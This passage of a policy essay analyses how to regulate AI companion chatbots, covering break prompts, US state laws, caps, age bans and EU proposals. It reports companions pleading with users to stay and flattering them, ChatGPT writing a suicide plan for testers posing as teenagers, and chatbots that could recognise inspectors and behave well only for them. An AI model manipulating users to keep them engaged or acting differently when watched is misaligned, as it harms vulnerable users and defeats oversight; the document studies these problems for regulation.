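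For some people, the urge to return to a companion may grow while they are away. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) quotes a woman who told her companion that she felt "really guilty" about not spending enough time with it, having earlier credited it with helping to keep her alive. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companions, one user described a panic attack after waking to find the site unavailable. An outage is probably more frightening than a pause that a person has chosen, because it has no known end. These accounts come from people with strong attachments and may not be typical, but they are reasons to doubt that a delay designed for Instagram would work on a companion.

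An experiment could settle this by giving companion users the same five versions of the limit and asking them every few minutes during the delay how much they want to return. It should also vary whether the limit arrives just after the companion has asked a question. If the question makes much difference, a rule about how conversations pause could matter more than the length of the delay.

People may also want a commitment that isn't about time. Lukoff and colleagues surveyed 606 American YouTube users and found that about half were trying to change their use or planned to within a month. More of their goals concerned what they watched than how much. The researchers then gave 46 people an app that could switch between a page of recommendations and a plain search box. People felt more in control and more satisfied with this app than with versions fixed in one mode, and their viewing matched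 their goals more closely, even though they could switch back at any moment. The equivalent for Adam might be a setting that stops his companion asking follow-up questions after eleven. The YouTube trial was small and each version lasted only a week, so it's unclear whether people would have drifted back to the recommendations.

### What the laws require

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Light measures in the two best-known companion laws, and in a Virginia law on social media, work as follows:

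| Law | Whom it protects | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | All users | A notice that the companion is not human, at the start (once a day is enough) and every three hours of continuing conversation | In force since November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | Users the company knows are minors | A reminder every three hours to take a break, and that the companion is not human | In force since January 2026 |
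| Virginia's SB 854 | Under-16s on social media | A limit of one hour a day on each service, which a parent can change | Blocked by a federal court |

For adults, SB 243 requires a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the companion was human. Both companion laws require protocols for users who express suicidal thoughts, which are a more urgent problem than lost sleep.

Reminders every three hours are far too infrequent to remedy overuse. In New York, Adam would see a notice when he started at eleven and another at two, just as he was putting the phone down. In California, he would get no break reminder because he is an adult. The interval also runs only while a conversation continues, so a company could argue that a pause to make tea restarts it.

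*When Compliance Is Not Safety*, an editorial on SB 243 and similar rules, criticises them for concentrating on disclosure and paperwork. In its example, a distressed teenager turns to a companion late at night, and the teenager's safety depends on how the chatbot responds, however many notices have appeared. Overuse also depends on the chatbot's behaviour, since a company could display every notice on time while its chatbot pleaded with the user to stay.

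### Virginia's default limit in court

Virginia's SB 854 went further than either companion law, but only for social media. It passed the legislature unanimously and took effect on 1 January 2026, with penalties of up to $7,500 per violation if a company failed to fix a problem within 30 days. The law defines social media as services where users interact with one another, so most private companions would fall outside it.

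NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and YouTube, challenged the law before it took effect. In its *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia accepted that social media can be addictive and that minors are particularly susceptible, but it barred the state from enforcing the law against NetChoice's members while the case continues.

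In its appeal brief, Virginia (2026) calls the limit a parental control with a one-hour default. But a fifteen-year-old cannot change that default, so it is a binding cap unless their parents change it. Judge Patricia Tolliver Giles objected to this, writing that the state cannot block minors' access to protected speech until parents override "a government-imposed default limit", according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Virginia Time Limits For Social Media*. She also found that the law treats speech differently according to its content, because it exempts news, sports and gaming sites, as Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Age Verification Law in Virginia Barred by Court* (2026) reports.

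A federal appeals court has since refused to lift the block, most recently in August, by two votes to one (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits*, 2026). At a hearing on the law, one of the court's judges spoke of a "Big Brother atmosphere" (Law360, *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits*). Other courts may see such laws differently, as a different appeals court sided with Georgia in October over a law restricting under-16s' access to social media (Reason, *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law*, 2026).

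The ruling leaves open whether a state could require a default limit that users themselves can switch off. Such a limit would restrict speech much less, and for adults it would need no parental consent. Some opponents of legislated limits would accept tools that leave the choice to families. Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* against legislating time limits or relying on warning labels, but wants companies to offer parents clear controls, including time limits. The CHATBOT Act, a federal bill introduced in April 2026, would let parents set time limits and turn off rewards and notifications.

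### Who designs the prompt?

If a law requires only that a prompt appear, the company decides what it looks like. A company that earns money from each extra hour earns most from a prompt that satisfies the law but that everyone dismisses. A company that charges a flat fee has mixed motives. It saves on computing when Adam goes to bed, but it would not want a prompt that led him to decide he could do without the companion.

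A companion app's maker can evade a rule on break prompts more easily than TikTok can, because the app can talk to the user. Its character could deliver the prompt, saying that it has to suggest a break but would be lonely without the user. The prompt would then become another of the clingy farewells that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. A rule should therefore require the app to show the prompt outside the conversation, keep the character silent until the user decides, and send no messages during the pause.

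A rule could also require apps to count minutes over the whole day, so that short breaks don't reset the total, and to make stopping as easy as continuing. It could let users tighten their own limits immediately but permanently loosen them only from the next day. They could still get extra time on a bad night after a short delay.

A company could follow even a very detailed rule and still word the prompt so that it has no effect. A regulator could instead ask the company to measure the effect. The company would show the prompt to a random half of willing users for three months, and an independent researcher would publish the difference between the two groups. On TikTok, such a trial would have revealed the 1.5-minute effect without a lawsuit.

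The researcher should measure the gap between how long people said in advance that they wanted to talk and how long they did, and check separately whether the prompt upset anyone. A target for total minutes would reward a company for driving Ruth away. The researcher should also ask what people did with the time they saved. *From Distraction to Dedication* (Aksoy, Lusher and Carrell, 2025) tested an app that rewards university students for staying off their phones in class. The app improved their focus and attendance, but they studied less outside class, and their grades did not clearly change.

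A year ago, Adam thought three hours was the right amount, so even a well-designed prompt would have done little for him. He would have chosen a generous limit or none, and clicked through every message. Cass Sunstein, a leading advocate of such nudges, writes in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that people who reject a nudge may well have good reasons, but that very strong evidence of a mistake might justify a mandate or a ban. He adds that Loewenstein, who co-wrote the 2003 case for asymmetric paternalism, now seems to favour coercion.

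## Do binding usage caps and age bans work?

A usage cap is a limit on time or access that the user cannot lift. It could have kept Adam from staying up late even before he saw a problem, but it would also have cut Ruth off in the middle of the afternoon. Governments that have tried caps and bans on games and social media have struggled to enforce them.

### When a limit beats a price

In the tax example, a charge of $1.50 an hour led Adam and Ruth each to cut their use from three hours a day to two. A two-hour cap would reduce their use by the same amount without taking $3 a day from each of them. Adam would again gain $2.25 a day and Ruth would again lose 75 cents.

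The cap works better than the tax if compulsive users pay little attention to prices. If Adam isn't thinking about money at midnight, a tax hardly affects him, but the cap still stops him and he still gains $2.25. However, he may ignore the price because he badly wants to keep talking, in which case the third hour is worth more to him. If that were why a charge of $1 an hour cut his use by only ten minutes, losing the whole third hour would leave him no better off. Giving up the first half-hour would benefit him, but giving up the second would cancel the gain. A regulator who sees only that he kept talking cannot tell which explanation is right.

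Caps also suit harm that rises steeply beyond some level of use. Suppose two hours a day are harmless, but each later hour costs the user $5 in lost sleep that they ignore. A tax on every hour discourages the harmless hours too, and some people will still go over. A cap at two hours affects only the harmful ones. More generally, the economist Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that when a government is unsure what cutting back will cost people, a limit does better than a price if the harm from each extra unit rises more steeply than the cost of giving up each extra unit. For companion AI, nobody knows where the harm starts to climb, or whether it does. In the four-week ChatGPT experiment by Fang and colleagues, no participant averaged even half an hour a day.

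A cap affects only people who would otherwise exceed it, so Camerer and colleagues' comparison of gains and losses needs to count only them. With the figures for Adam and Ruth, a two-hour cap does more good than harm if more than one in four of these people are compulsive users. A cap can pass this test even if compulsive use is rare among all users, provided heavy use is a good sign of compulsion. If half of the people who talk for more than six hours a day are compulsive, a six-hour cap passes easily.

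But any cap that shortens Adam's three hours would also shorten Ruth's. A curfew would restrict Adam but not Ruth, because he talks after midnight and she talks in the afternoon. It would also shut out a nurse coming off a late shift, or a widower who can't sleep. South Korea tried this kind of curfew on video games.

### South Korea's midnight shutdown

From November 2011 until 2021, South Korea barred online game companies from serving anyone under 16 between midnight and 6 a.m. *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2018) used a national survey from 2011 to 2015 to compare adolescents covered by the law, including 76,048 boys, with older ones. Internet use fell slightly more among the younger adolescents in 2012 but rose again from 2013, and the law had no meaningful effect on internet addiction or hours of sleep.

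The survey measured total internet use, so it would show little change for a fourteen-year-old who switched from games to videos at midnight. This weakens it as evidence on whether the law reduced gaming, but matters less if the aim was to get children to bed.

### China's limits on games

China went much further. From November 2019, it required game companies to limit under-18s to 90 minutes of play a day, or three hours on public holidays, and to shut them out from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m. From September 2021, it allowed them to play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays.

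Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment*, tested these limits with records from Unity, a company whose software many developers use to build games. The main data covered 7.04 billion hours of play by about 2.4 billion player profiles in the 11 weeks before and after the 2019 rule. The researchers counted play as heavy if someone played for more than four hours a day, six days a week. They later repeated the comparison for the 2021 rule:

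| | Heavy players before | Heavy players after | Weekly hours before | Weekly hours after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 rule | 0.77% | 0.88% | 1.64 | 1.76 |
| 2021 rule | 0.44% | 0.59% | 1.29 | 1.51 |

Heavy play rose slightly both times. Zendle and colleagues don't think the 2019 rule caused the increase, because heavy play rose by as much or more in Russia, Poland, Sweden and several other countries over the same weeks. They also found no fall in heavy play among 10,000 individual players they followed, including some who seemed to be playing from abroad after the rule and may have been disguising their location.

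The study's main weakness is that its records contain no ages. Tencent, one of China's largest game companies, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020. If the share was similar in Unity's data, every child in China could have stopped playing and total hours would have fallen by only about 6%. Average play per account rose by more than that, 7%. The researchers still think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective. The data show that heavy play in this part of the market was as common after the rule as before, but they provide very little evidence about children.

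By contrast, a later study, *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2025), found that most adolescents complied with the 2021 limit and that they spent less time on online games. The two findings could both be right, because Unity's data come mainly from small developers, who have fewer resources for checking ages than Tencent does, and some heavy players may have moved to their games.

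Zhou and colleagues found the effect across all gamers, not just heavy ones. This is to be expected, because a limit of three hours in an ordinary week restricts almost anyone who likes games. Children without a gaming problem therefore probably accounted for many of the lost hours. Some heavy players may also have switched to short videos.

### Australia's under-16 ban

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required ten social media platforms, including TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalties, but a platform that systematically fails to do so can be fined up to A$49.5 million. By mid-December, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*.

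Far fewer children stopped using the platforms than this number suggests. The country's online safety regulator surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the ban and again about three months after it began. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives these results:

| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
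| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Agreed that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |

Few children needed a clever workaround to stay on the platforms. Half of those who still had an account said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or over. Only 7% had used a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. The children reported little or no change in their well-being or in problematic use, which is unsurprising because so many were still on the platforms. They also used AI chatbots, which the ban does not cover, about as often as before.

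This survey had no comparison group, but Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, followed 408 adolescents and compared those just under 16 with those just over, who should differ only in whether the ban applies to them. They found no clear difference in use at the age threshold. More than 85% of the under-16s still used restricted platforms, and between 15% and 19% reported using a fake account.

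But the study was small. It was designed to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, so it could easily have missed a gap of ten. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16, which is what one would expect if the ban had some effect. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said it was too early to conclude that the policy had failed.

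Enforcement may improve. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports that the regulator is investigating five platforms and that the government plans to double the maximum fine. But even a well-enforced ban might do little for the average teenager's mental health. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that reviews have found only small associations between social media and adolescent mental health.

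In the Australian survey, the share of children who thought that those without social media were missing out fell from 43% to 36%. This is promising because a ban that reduces the pressure to stay on social media because peers do could help children who would not have left on their own. That benefit may not carry over to companion AI, which mostly lacks this pressure, so a ban on companions would have to help mainly by reducing each child's own use.

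### Character.AI's cut-off for under-18s

The closest thing to a test on companion AI came from a company, Character.AI, rather than a government. On 29 October 2025, it announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. *Inside Character.AI and OpenAI's Policy Changes to Protect Younger and Vulnerable Users* describes how the company first limited them to two hours a day and then reduced the limit to zero. Character.AI also planned to introduce its own age-checking model, backed by other companies' tools.

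After Character.AI shut down open chats for under-18s, they could still use the app to make videos and stories. According to YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens*, Character.AI soon added a choose-your-own-adventure format, in which teenagers pick characters and make choices within a structured plot. This keeps some of the fiction but removes the unlimited conversation, so it might suit people who wanted role-play better than those who wanted a friend.

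Little is known about what these teenagers did next. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes the app's age rules as weakly enforced and easy to evade with a false age, and cites anecdotal evidence that young people still get in. Jones, in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*, describes how those shut out reacted. No study appears to have followed a group of them to find out how many gave up companions, moved to another app or spent more time with friends. Character.AI could have learned a lot by staggering the cut-off at random over several months and surveying its users throughout.

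Some teenagers accept that younger users need protection but object to a blanket ban. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, one user recommended sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual content, and another said that many teenagers come for comfort, creativity and help through hard times. Researchers who studied young people's use of the app similarly argue in Child Mags' *How do teens really use AI companions?* that the ban also ended playful and creative experiments.

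### China's companion rules, and bans elsewhere

In December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft would require these services to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. Users could carry on, so this would not be the two-hour limit that news reports often mention.

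The draft was stricter in other ways. It would require companies to provide an easy way to leave an emotional companion and forbid them from obstructing users who try, which would cover the pleas to stay that De Freitas and colleagues recorded when users said goodbye. Minors would need a guardian's consent for emotional companionship, and guardians could limit their time. The government did not propose a fixed cap on companion use, even for children, though it limits them to three hours of online games a week.

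Most age bans elsewhere concern social media. Barnes and colleagues report that in June 2026 the British government announced plans to stop platforms serving under-16s, and France's National Assembly has passed a bill for under-15s. Like Virginia's law, these bans may well miss private companions. In the United States, the GUARD Act, a Senate bill introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. Ambrose counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026, though many propose safeguards rather than bans.

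### What happens when people lose a companion

People who permanently lose an AI companion may grieve, whereas children locked out of a game under China's rules can play again on Friday. The best evidence comes from 2023, when Replika removed erotic role-play and many users felt that their companion had become someone else. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes a study that compared users' Reddit posts before and after this change, and before and after OpenAI's move from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Both changes angered people, but posts after Replika's showed more sadness, more signs of poor mental health and more talk of having lost the companion completely.

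The same researchers asked Replika users how they would feel about losing various things they were fond of. Users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, including a favourite app, game character or car, and expected to mourn only a pet more. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed, which suggests that they thought of the companion as a relationship rather than a product.

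Individual accounts fit the pattern, although people who post on Reddit after an unwelcome change are likely to be among the most upset, and people often misjudge how long they will grieve. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises one account from a user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion over more than a year. When an update made the companion colder, the user felt rejected, grieved and stopped using it altogether. The user was isolated and heavily dependent, so an outsider might count this as a cure, though it was painful and unplanned.

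These findings count against bans more than against daily caps. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) distinguishes between losing a companion and losing one way of reaching it, as when the app SpicyChat disappeared from iPhones but remained available elsewhere. Losing one way of reaching a companion is inconvenient and may worry people, but it need not interrupt the relationship. A daily cap interrupts it only until the next day, when the same character is still there and remembers the user.

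If a government bans companions for some users, the risk of distress is a reason to phase out their access gradually. In the social media experiment, about 30% of a habit remained after three weeks, so most of a similar habit might fade over two months of falling limits. Character.AI allowed less than four weeks. The teenagers in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* asked for time to adjust and for something to replace the support they were losing.

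But a long taper could prolong the distress of losing a chatbot. In the British trial, distress about the weekly conversations ending rose most in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose the chatbot for good. A long taper would also be the wrong choice for a child whom a chatbot is encouraging to self-harm. Letting people save their conversations and say goodbye might make the ending less painful. Nobody appears to have compared a gradual ending with an abrupt one.

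### Enforcing a limit across services

If one app stops Adam after two hours, he can open another. To limit him to two hours in total, a regulator would need every service to identify him and report his usage to a shared record. A gaming record would show that someone plays too much, but a companion record would be more sensitive because it would show when a named person was lonely and for how long.

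General assistants are hard to cap for the same reason they are hard to tax. A cap on the whole assistant would also cut off homework and office work. To cap only emotional conversations, the company would have to classify each conversation and add that classification to the user's record.

An age ban does not require a company to count minutes, but the company cannot identify children without checking adults too. Ruth, at 71, might have to show a passport or have a camera estimate her age before she could talk about her illness. According to *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), such checks should make forbidden access at least substantially harder without having disproportionate side effects. Stricter checks usually make access harder but have worse side effects. Many Australian children stayed on the platforms because nobody checked their ages, so their experience is little evidence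 of how well strict checks would work.

Ambrose proposes a less intrusive method, in which parents mark a device as a child's and the device signals this to every app. Companies would not have to collect identity documents, and adults would not have to prove their age. But the method depends on parents knowing there is something to block. In the Australian survey, the share of social media users aged 10 to 15 whose parents didn't know they used it rose from 23% to 33% after the ban.

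Zendle and colleagues argue that limits on young people's online behaviour need industry-wide compliance and age checks that are hard to evade. If only the best-known companies comply, the heaviest users may move to the least careful ones. That would be worse for AI companions than for games, because a company that ignores an age limit might also ignore a message about suicide.

### Should the rules differ for minors?

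The usual objection to correcting an internality, that adults are the best judges of their own interests, has less force for a thirteen-year-old. De Freitas notes that adolescents' social sensitivity develops faster than their impulse control, which could make it harder for them to leave a chatbot that acts hurt. They also have little experience of close relationships to compare it with. The test for adults, what the person would choose in advance, is less useful for someone whose long-run preferences are still forming. Governments already restrict children's access to alcohol and gambling on similar grounds, without estimating what each child would have wanted.

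The case for protecting minors does not settle whether to ban companions for them. A 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers, cited by De Freitas, found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 13% used one daily. A ban would affect all of them to reach a minority of heavy users. About 12% used companions for emotional or mental health support, and some of those teenagers may have nobody else they are willing to confide in.

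Ambrose argues that bans cut children off from useful tools, and that parents can account for differences between children better than a single rule can. Leaving the decision to parents works best when they are attentive, and a child who confides in a chatbot at midnight may not have attentive parents. A ban does not depend on parents' attention, but it may remove a source of comfort from that child. How much that matters depends on what the child does instead, which nobody measured after Character.AI's cut-off.

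Another criticism is that laws for minors protect too few people. *Are We Still Rational Actors?* (Xin, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines the companion laws of New York and California and argues that companions can wear down anyone's ability to decide for themselves. It calls for "protective friction" and designs that help people correct mistakes. Such measures could help Adam, who at 29 is too old for any age ban to cover. A binding cap extended to adults would also reach him, but it is the rule Ruth has most reason to fear, and it would bring tracking that everyone has reason to dislike.

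## Can the law restrict what a companion is optimised for?

An objective restriction is a rule on what a product may be trained, tested or designed to maximise. Adam would still be free to talk to his companion until two in the morning, but the company could not optimise it to keep him talking. A tax or a cap is meant to offset temptation, γ, once it exists, whereas an objective restriction is meant to stop the company from raising it. Ruth would lose nothing unless the rule also removed something she likes about her companion. Adam might still stay up, because he could enjoy talking to a chatbot even if nobody had tuned it to be hard to leave.

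### Objectives, features and outcomes

Lawmakers can aim at the company's objective, at particular features of the product, or at what happens to users:

| Target | Example of a rule | What an inspector would examine | How a company could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | No training or selecting of replies to lengthen conversations | Training labels, launch criteria, internal dashboards | Maximise renewals instead |
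| Feature | No simulated sadness at parting, no rewards for daily visits | The chatbot's behaviour in scripted conversations | Find a tactic the rule does not name |
| Outcome | No design that makes users dependent | Surveys and trials of users | Measure too early, or only among happy customers |

The law could target a companion's features, the dependency it causes, or the objective it is optimised for. Features are the easiest to check, but a list of banned features goes out of date. A rule about dependency covers any method a company might invent, but by the time anyone can measure the dependency, the harm has happened. A rule about objectives could prevent that harm, but the evidence of what a companion is optimised for is inside the company.

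### What an inspector would look for

The labels used to train a reward model are the most direct evidence of what a companion is optimised for. Anyone who read the code behind Chai's labels, for example, would quickly see that the training rewarded replies that kept people writing.

Harmless training labels would not prove a company innocent, though. In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, Goutbeek (2026) notes that models trained on human feedback learn that people respond well to compliments and agreement. A chatbot could therefore become flattering and hard to leave even if nobody recorded how long people talked to it. A company that licenses its model from another may have no labels to show.

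Launch criteria matter even if the training is spotless, because choosing between versions is also a way of optimising. Suppose a company writes 20 versions of its chatbot's instructions, which differ by chance in how clingy they make it. It tries them all on live users and keeps the one with the highest retention. The highest of 20 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between retention and clinginess is 0.5, the winner will on average be clingier than the typical version by:

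0.5 × 1.87 = 0.93 standard deviations

Each round of tests starts from the version that won the last one. After a few rounds the chatbot could be very clingy, although nobody wanted or trained it to be. An inspector would therefore need the records of these tests, including what the company measured and which result decided the launch.

Internal dashboards show which numbers managers watch, but companies can easily make them look better once they know that inspectors will read them. The public learned how TikTok measured the success of its time limit only because a state sued. A law could require companies to keep their test results for several years, so that a regulator would not have to wait for a lawsuit to see them.

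### Testing the chatbot itself

An inspector can also ignore the company's files and talk to the product. De Freitas and colleagues did this when they had a language model say goodbye 200 times on each of six apps. That is plenty to find a tactic used in a third of goodbyes, but too few to find a rare one. If one goodbye in 1,000 gets a guilt-inducing reply, the chance that 200 conversations will miss it is:

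0.999²⁰⁰ = 0.82

An app with a million goodbyes a day would send a thousand such replies daily, but the inspector would need to check about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of finding one.

Test conversations also need to be long, because short ones can miss the most harmful responses. Goutbeek describes tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, whose researchers posed as 13-year-olds. ChatGPT gave them information about self-harm within two minutes and wrote a suicide plan and note after 65 minutes.

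Dependency may take weeks to develop. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them and promises always to be there. No single message looks harmful, so a tester would have to keep the same account for a month or more to find the pattern. A language model could play the child cheaply, but that would not show whether a real child would become dependent.

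Companies might also learn to recognise testers. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them, and a chatbot that behaves well only towards inspectors would be easier to build. Test accounts should therefore look like ordinary customers' accounts, with paid subscriptions and months of history.

To measure dependency itself, a regulator needs a trial with human participants. A new trial would need about 330 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the larger gap in dependency profiles from the British trial, 27% against 18%. For the smaller gap, 25% against 21%, it would need about 1,700 per version. A company with millions of users could run a trial that size, but a start-up with 3,000 customers could not. The results would also take a month.

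### Obeying the rule and missing the point

Suppose a law forbids companies to maximise the time people spend, and a company has three versions of its companion to choose from. These figures are invented:

| Version | Minutes a day | Renewals per 100 users | Users per 100 who would choose it in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says goodnight and stops | 30 | 80 | 70 |
| Begs people to stay | 45 | 78 | 40 |
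| Says each morning that it missed them | 34 | 86 | 45 |

Before the law, the company launches the version that begs. Afterwards, it can choose between versions by renewals instead of minutes, launch the one that says it missed people, and truthfully declare that it no longer looks at minutes. Most of its users would have preferred the version that begs. Chai's retention results suggest that this scenario is realistic.

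Forbidding companies to maximise renewals as well would go too far. Newspapers and gyms also want their customers to renew, and they usually achieve this by offering something worth paying for. A better rule would let a company pursue renewals but require it to show that a new version did not gain them through features that users would choose in advance not to have.

Goutbeek instead proposes removing some of the motive for maximising engagement by restricting advertising on AI products that people use for emotional or therapeutic purposes. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would bring advertising to ChatGPT's free tier. A restriction would make long conversations less profitable, but a company that sells subscriptions would still benefit from users' attachment, which Goutbeek argues can lock in customers much as a network of friends does on social media.

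### Engagement clauses in the state laws

American states have mostly restricted engagement tactics only when the user is a child. Tobey and colleagues find that ten of the twelve companion laws passed by September 2026 impose extra obligations towards minors, while those in New York and Rhode Island do not. These obligations generally include taking "reasonable measures" to prevent emotional manipulation, dependency, and manipulative engagement such as offering points or rewards. Most apply when the company knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor.

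All twelve laws require AI notices and suicide protocols, but they give adults little other protection. Washington's law also forbids a chatbot from claiming to anyone that it is human, but none of these rules addresses Adam's late nights.

The wording of a law affects how a company can defend itself. If a law requires reasonable measures, a company can point to its tests and policies even when the chatbot misbehaves. Connecticut's stricter law forbids a company from offering a companion to minors if the company could reasonably foresee that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions.

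In September, California's governor signed a law that requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). An auditor with access to launch criteria could discover an objective that no conversation would reveal. Whether the audits will uncover such objectives depends on what auditors must examine.

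### New York's list of unsafe features

New York's S9051B, signed on 28 October 2026, has the most detailed list of banned features. The bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), bans twelve kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" for under-18s from 1 January 2027. Several concern the chatbot's relationship with the user. It may not suggest that it is alive or has human emotions, claim a personal relationship with the user, make emotional appeals, or flatter. It also may not ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings, or use personal information the user gave it more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session.

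These clauses would cover a companion that acts hurt when a child leaves. They might not cover the "one more thing" farewell, which appeals to curiosity and need not express emotion. The attorney general can extend coverage to features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, but a plain cliffhanger might do neither.

Only one clause mentions engagement, and it bans outputs that "optimize user engagement that supersede the covered AI companion's safety guardrails". A company may therefore still optimise for engagement as long as its guardrails hold, and the clause places little restriction on a company with few guardrails. The clause also applies to outputs, so an inspector who found a reward model trained on engagement would still need to show what it had led the chatbot to write.

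The state can seek up to $25,000 per violation, the return of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law does not define a violation. If each message counted as one, a thousand clingy replies to children could cost up to $25 million.

The restrictions also apply to adults until the company has established their age by an approved method. Ticking a box to confirm they are over 18 is not enough. Ruth would have to verify her age to keep a companion that remembers her illness from one day to the next, although the company must offer at least one method that either doesn't need government identification or keeps her anonymous to the company. If Adam never verified his age, his companion would be less affectionate and have a shorter memory, which might help him. But this benefit would be incidental, because the law was written for children,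 and he could lift the restrictions in minutes by verifying his age.

### Europe's "emotional dependencies" test

The European Union had no rules specific to AI companions when Negreiro and Anaç (2026) reviewed the subject for the European Parliament in May, though its general laws on AI, online services and data protection could apply. The European Commission has since proposed two laws. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

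The Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Roeingh explains that Article 14 would apply to companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Companies would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a chatbot could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations unless safety required it. Companies would have to assess risks before launch, and all but the smallest would have to keep monitoring afterwards.

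This test depends on a feature's effects, but a company has to apply it before those effects occur. It must predict whether the feature will turn attachment into dependency, and Roeingh finds no clear boundary between them. A ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old may also react differently to the same companion. Article 14 does not expressly mention how companies train their models, even though training can produce agreeable, human-like replies that make a chatbot feel like a friend. A company could remove every feature labelled "friendship" and keep the reward model that trained the chatbot to make users miss it.

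### The Digital Fairness Act

The other proposal, the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), covers consumers of all ages. It would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices and add rules on addictive design. The Commission published it on 11 November, and the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would apply twelve months after entering into force, with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

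Article 17 deals with features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, streaks and certain AI interactions. A leaked draft covered AI systems that prolong use by simulating a relationship, according to a Chinese news report, 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026). Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, complains in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the remedy is mostly to let users switch these features off. The Commission considered requiring companies to switch them off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience.

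For companions, the off switch could still be valuable. Adam could turn off messages that call him back, and Ruth could leave everything on. But Adam would have to find the switch and want to use it, and a company could make it as tedious as a cookie banner, as Domínguez de Olazábal suggests. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported action on addictive design preferred to have people opt in. People who answer such consultations are hardly typical users, so the figure is weak evidence of what Ruth would prefer.

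Other articles might do more than the off switch. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026) that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. The proposal also bans interfaces that manipulate consumers and blacklists repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A companion's pleading each time a user says goodbye closely resembles such attempts, although no court has considered whether a chatbot's reply counts as part of an interface. Article 29 forbids conduct that undermines compliance with the new rules, which could apply to a company that switched off one feature and rebuilt its effect in another.

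The proposal also offers people stronger protection when a personal circumstance is "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Bereavement might qualify, but Adam's ordinary loneliness at midnight may not, even if his companion is very good at detecting it.

| Law | What it would restrict | Does it protect adults? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the twelve state laws | Manipulative engagement and emotional manipulation | Only through notices and crisis protocols | Some in force, most from 2027 |
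| New York's S9051B | Twelve features, many of them relational | Until they verify their age | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| EU KIDS Act | Features likely to create emotional dependencies | Perhaps, if they share a product with minors | Proposed |
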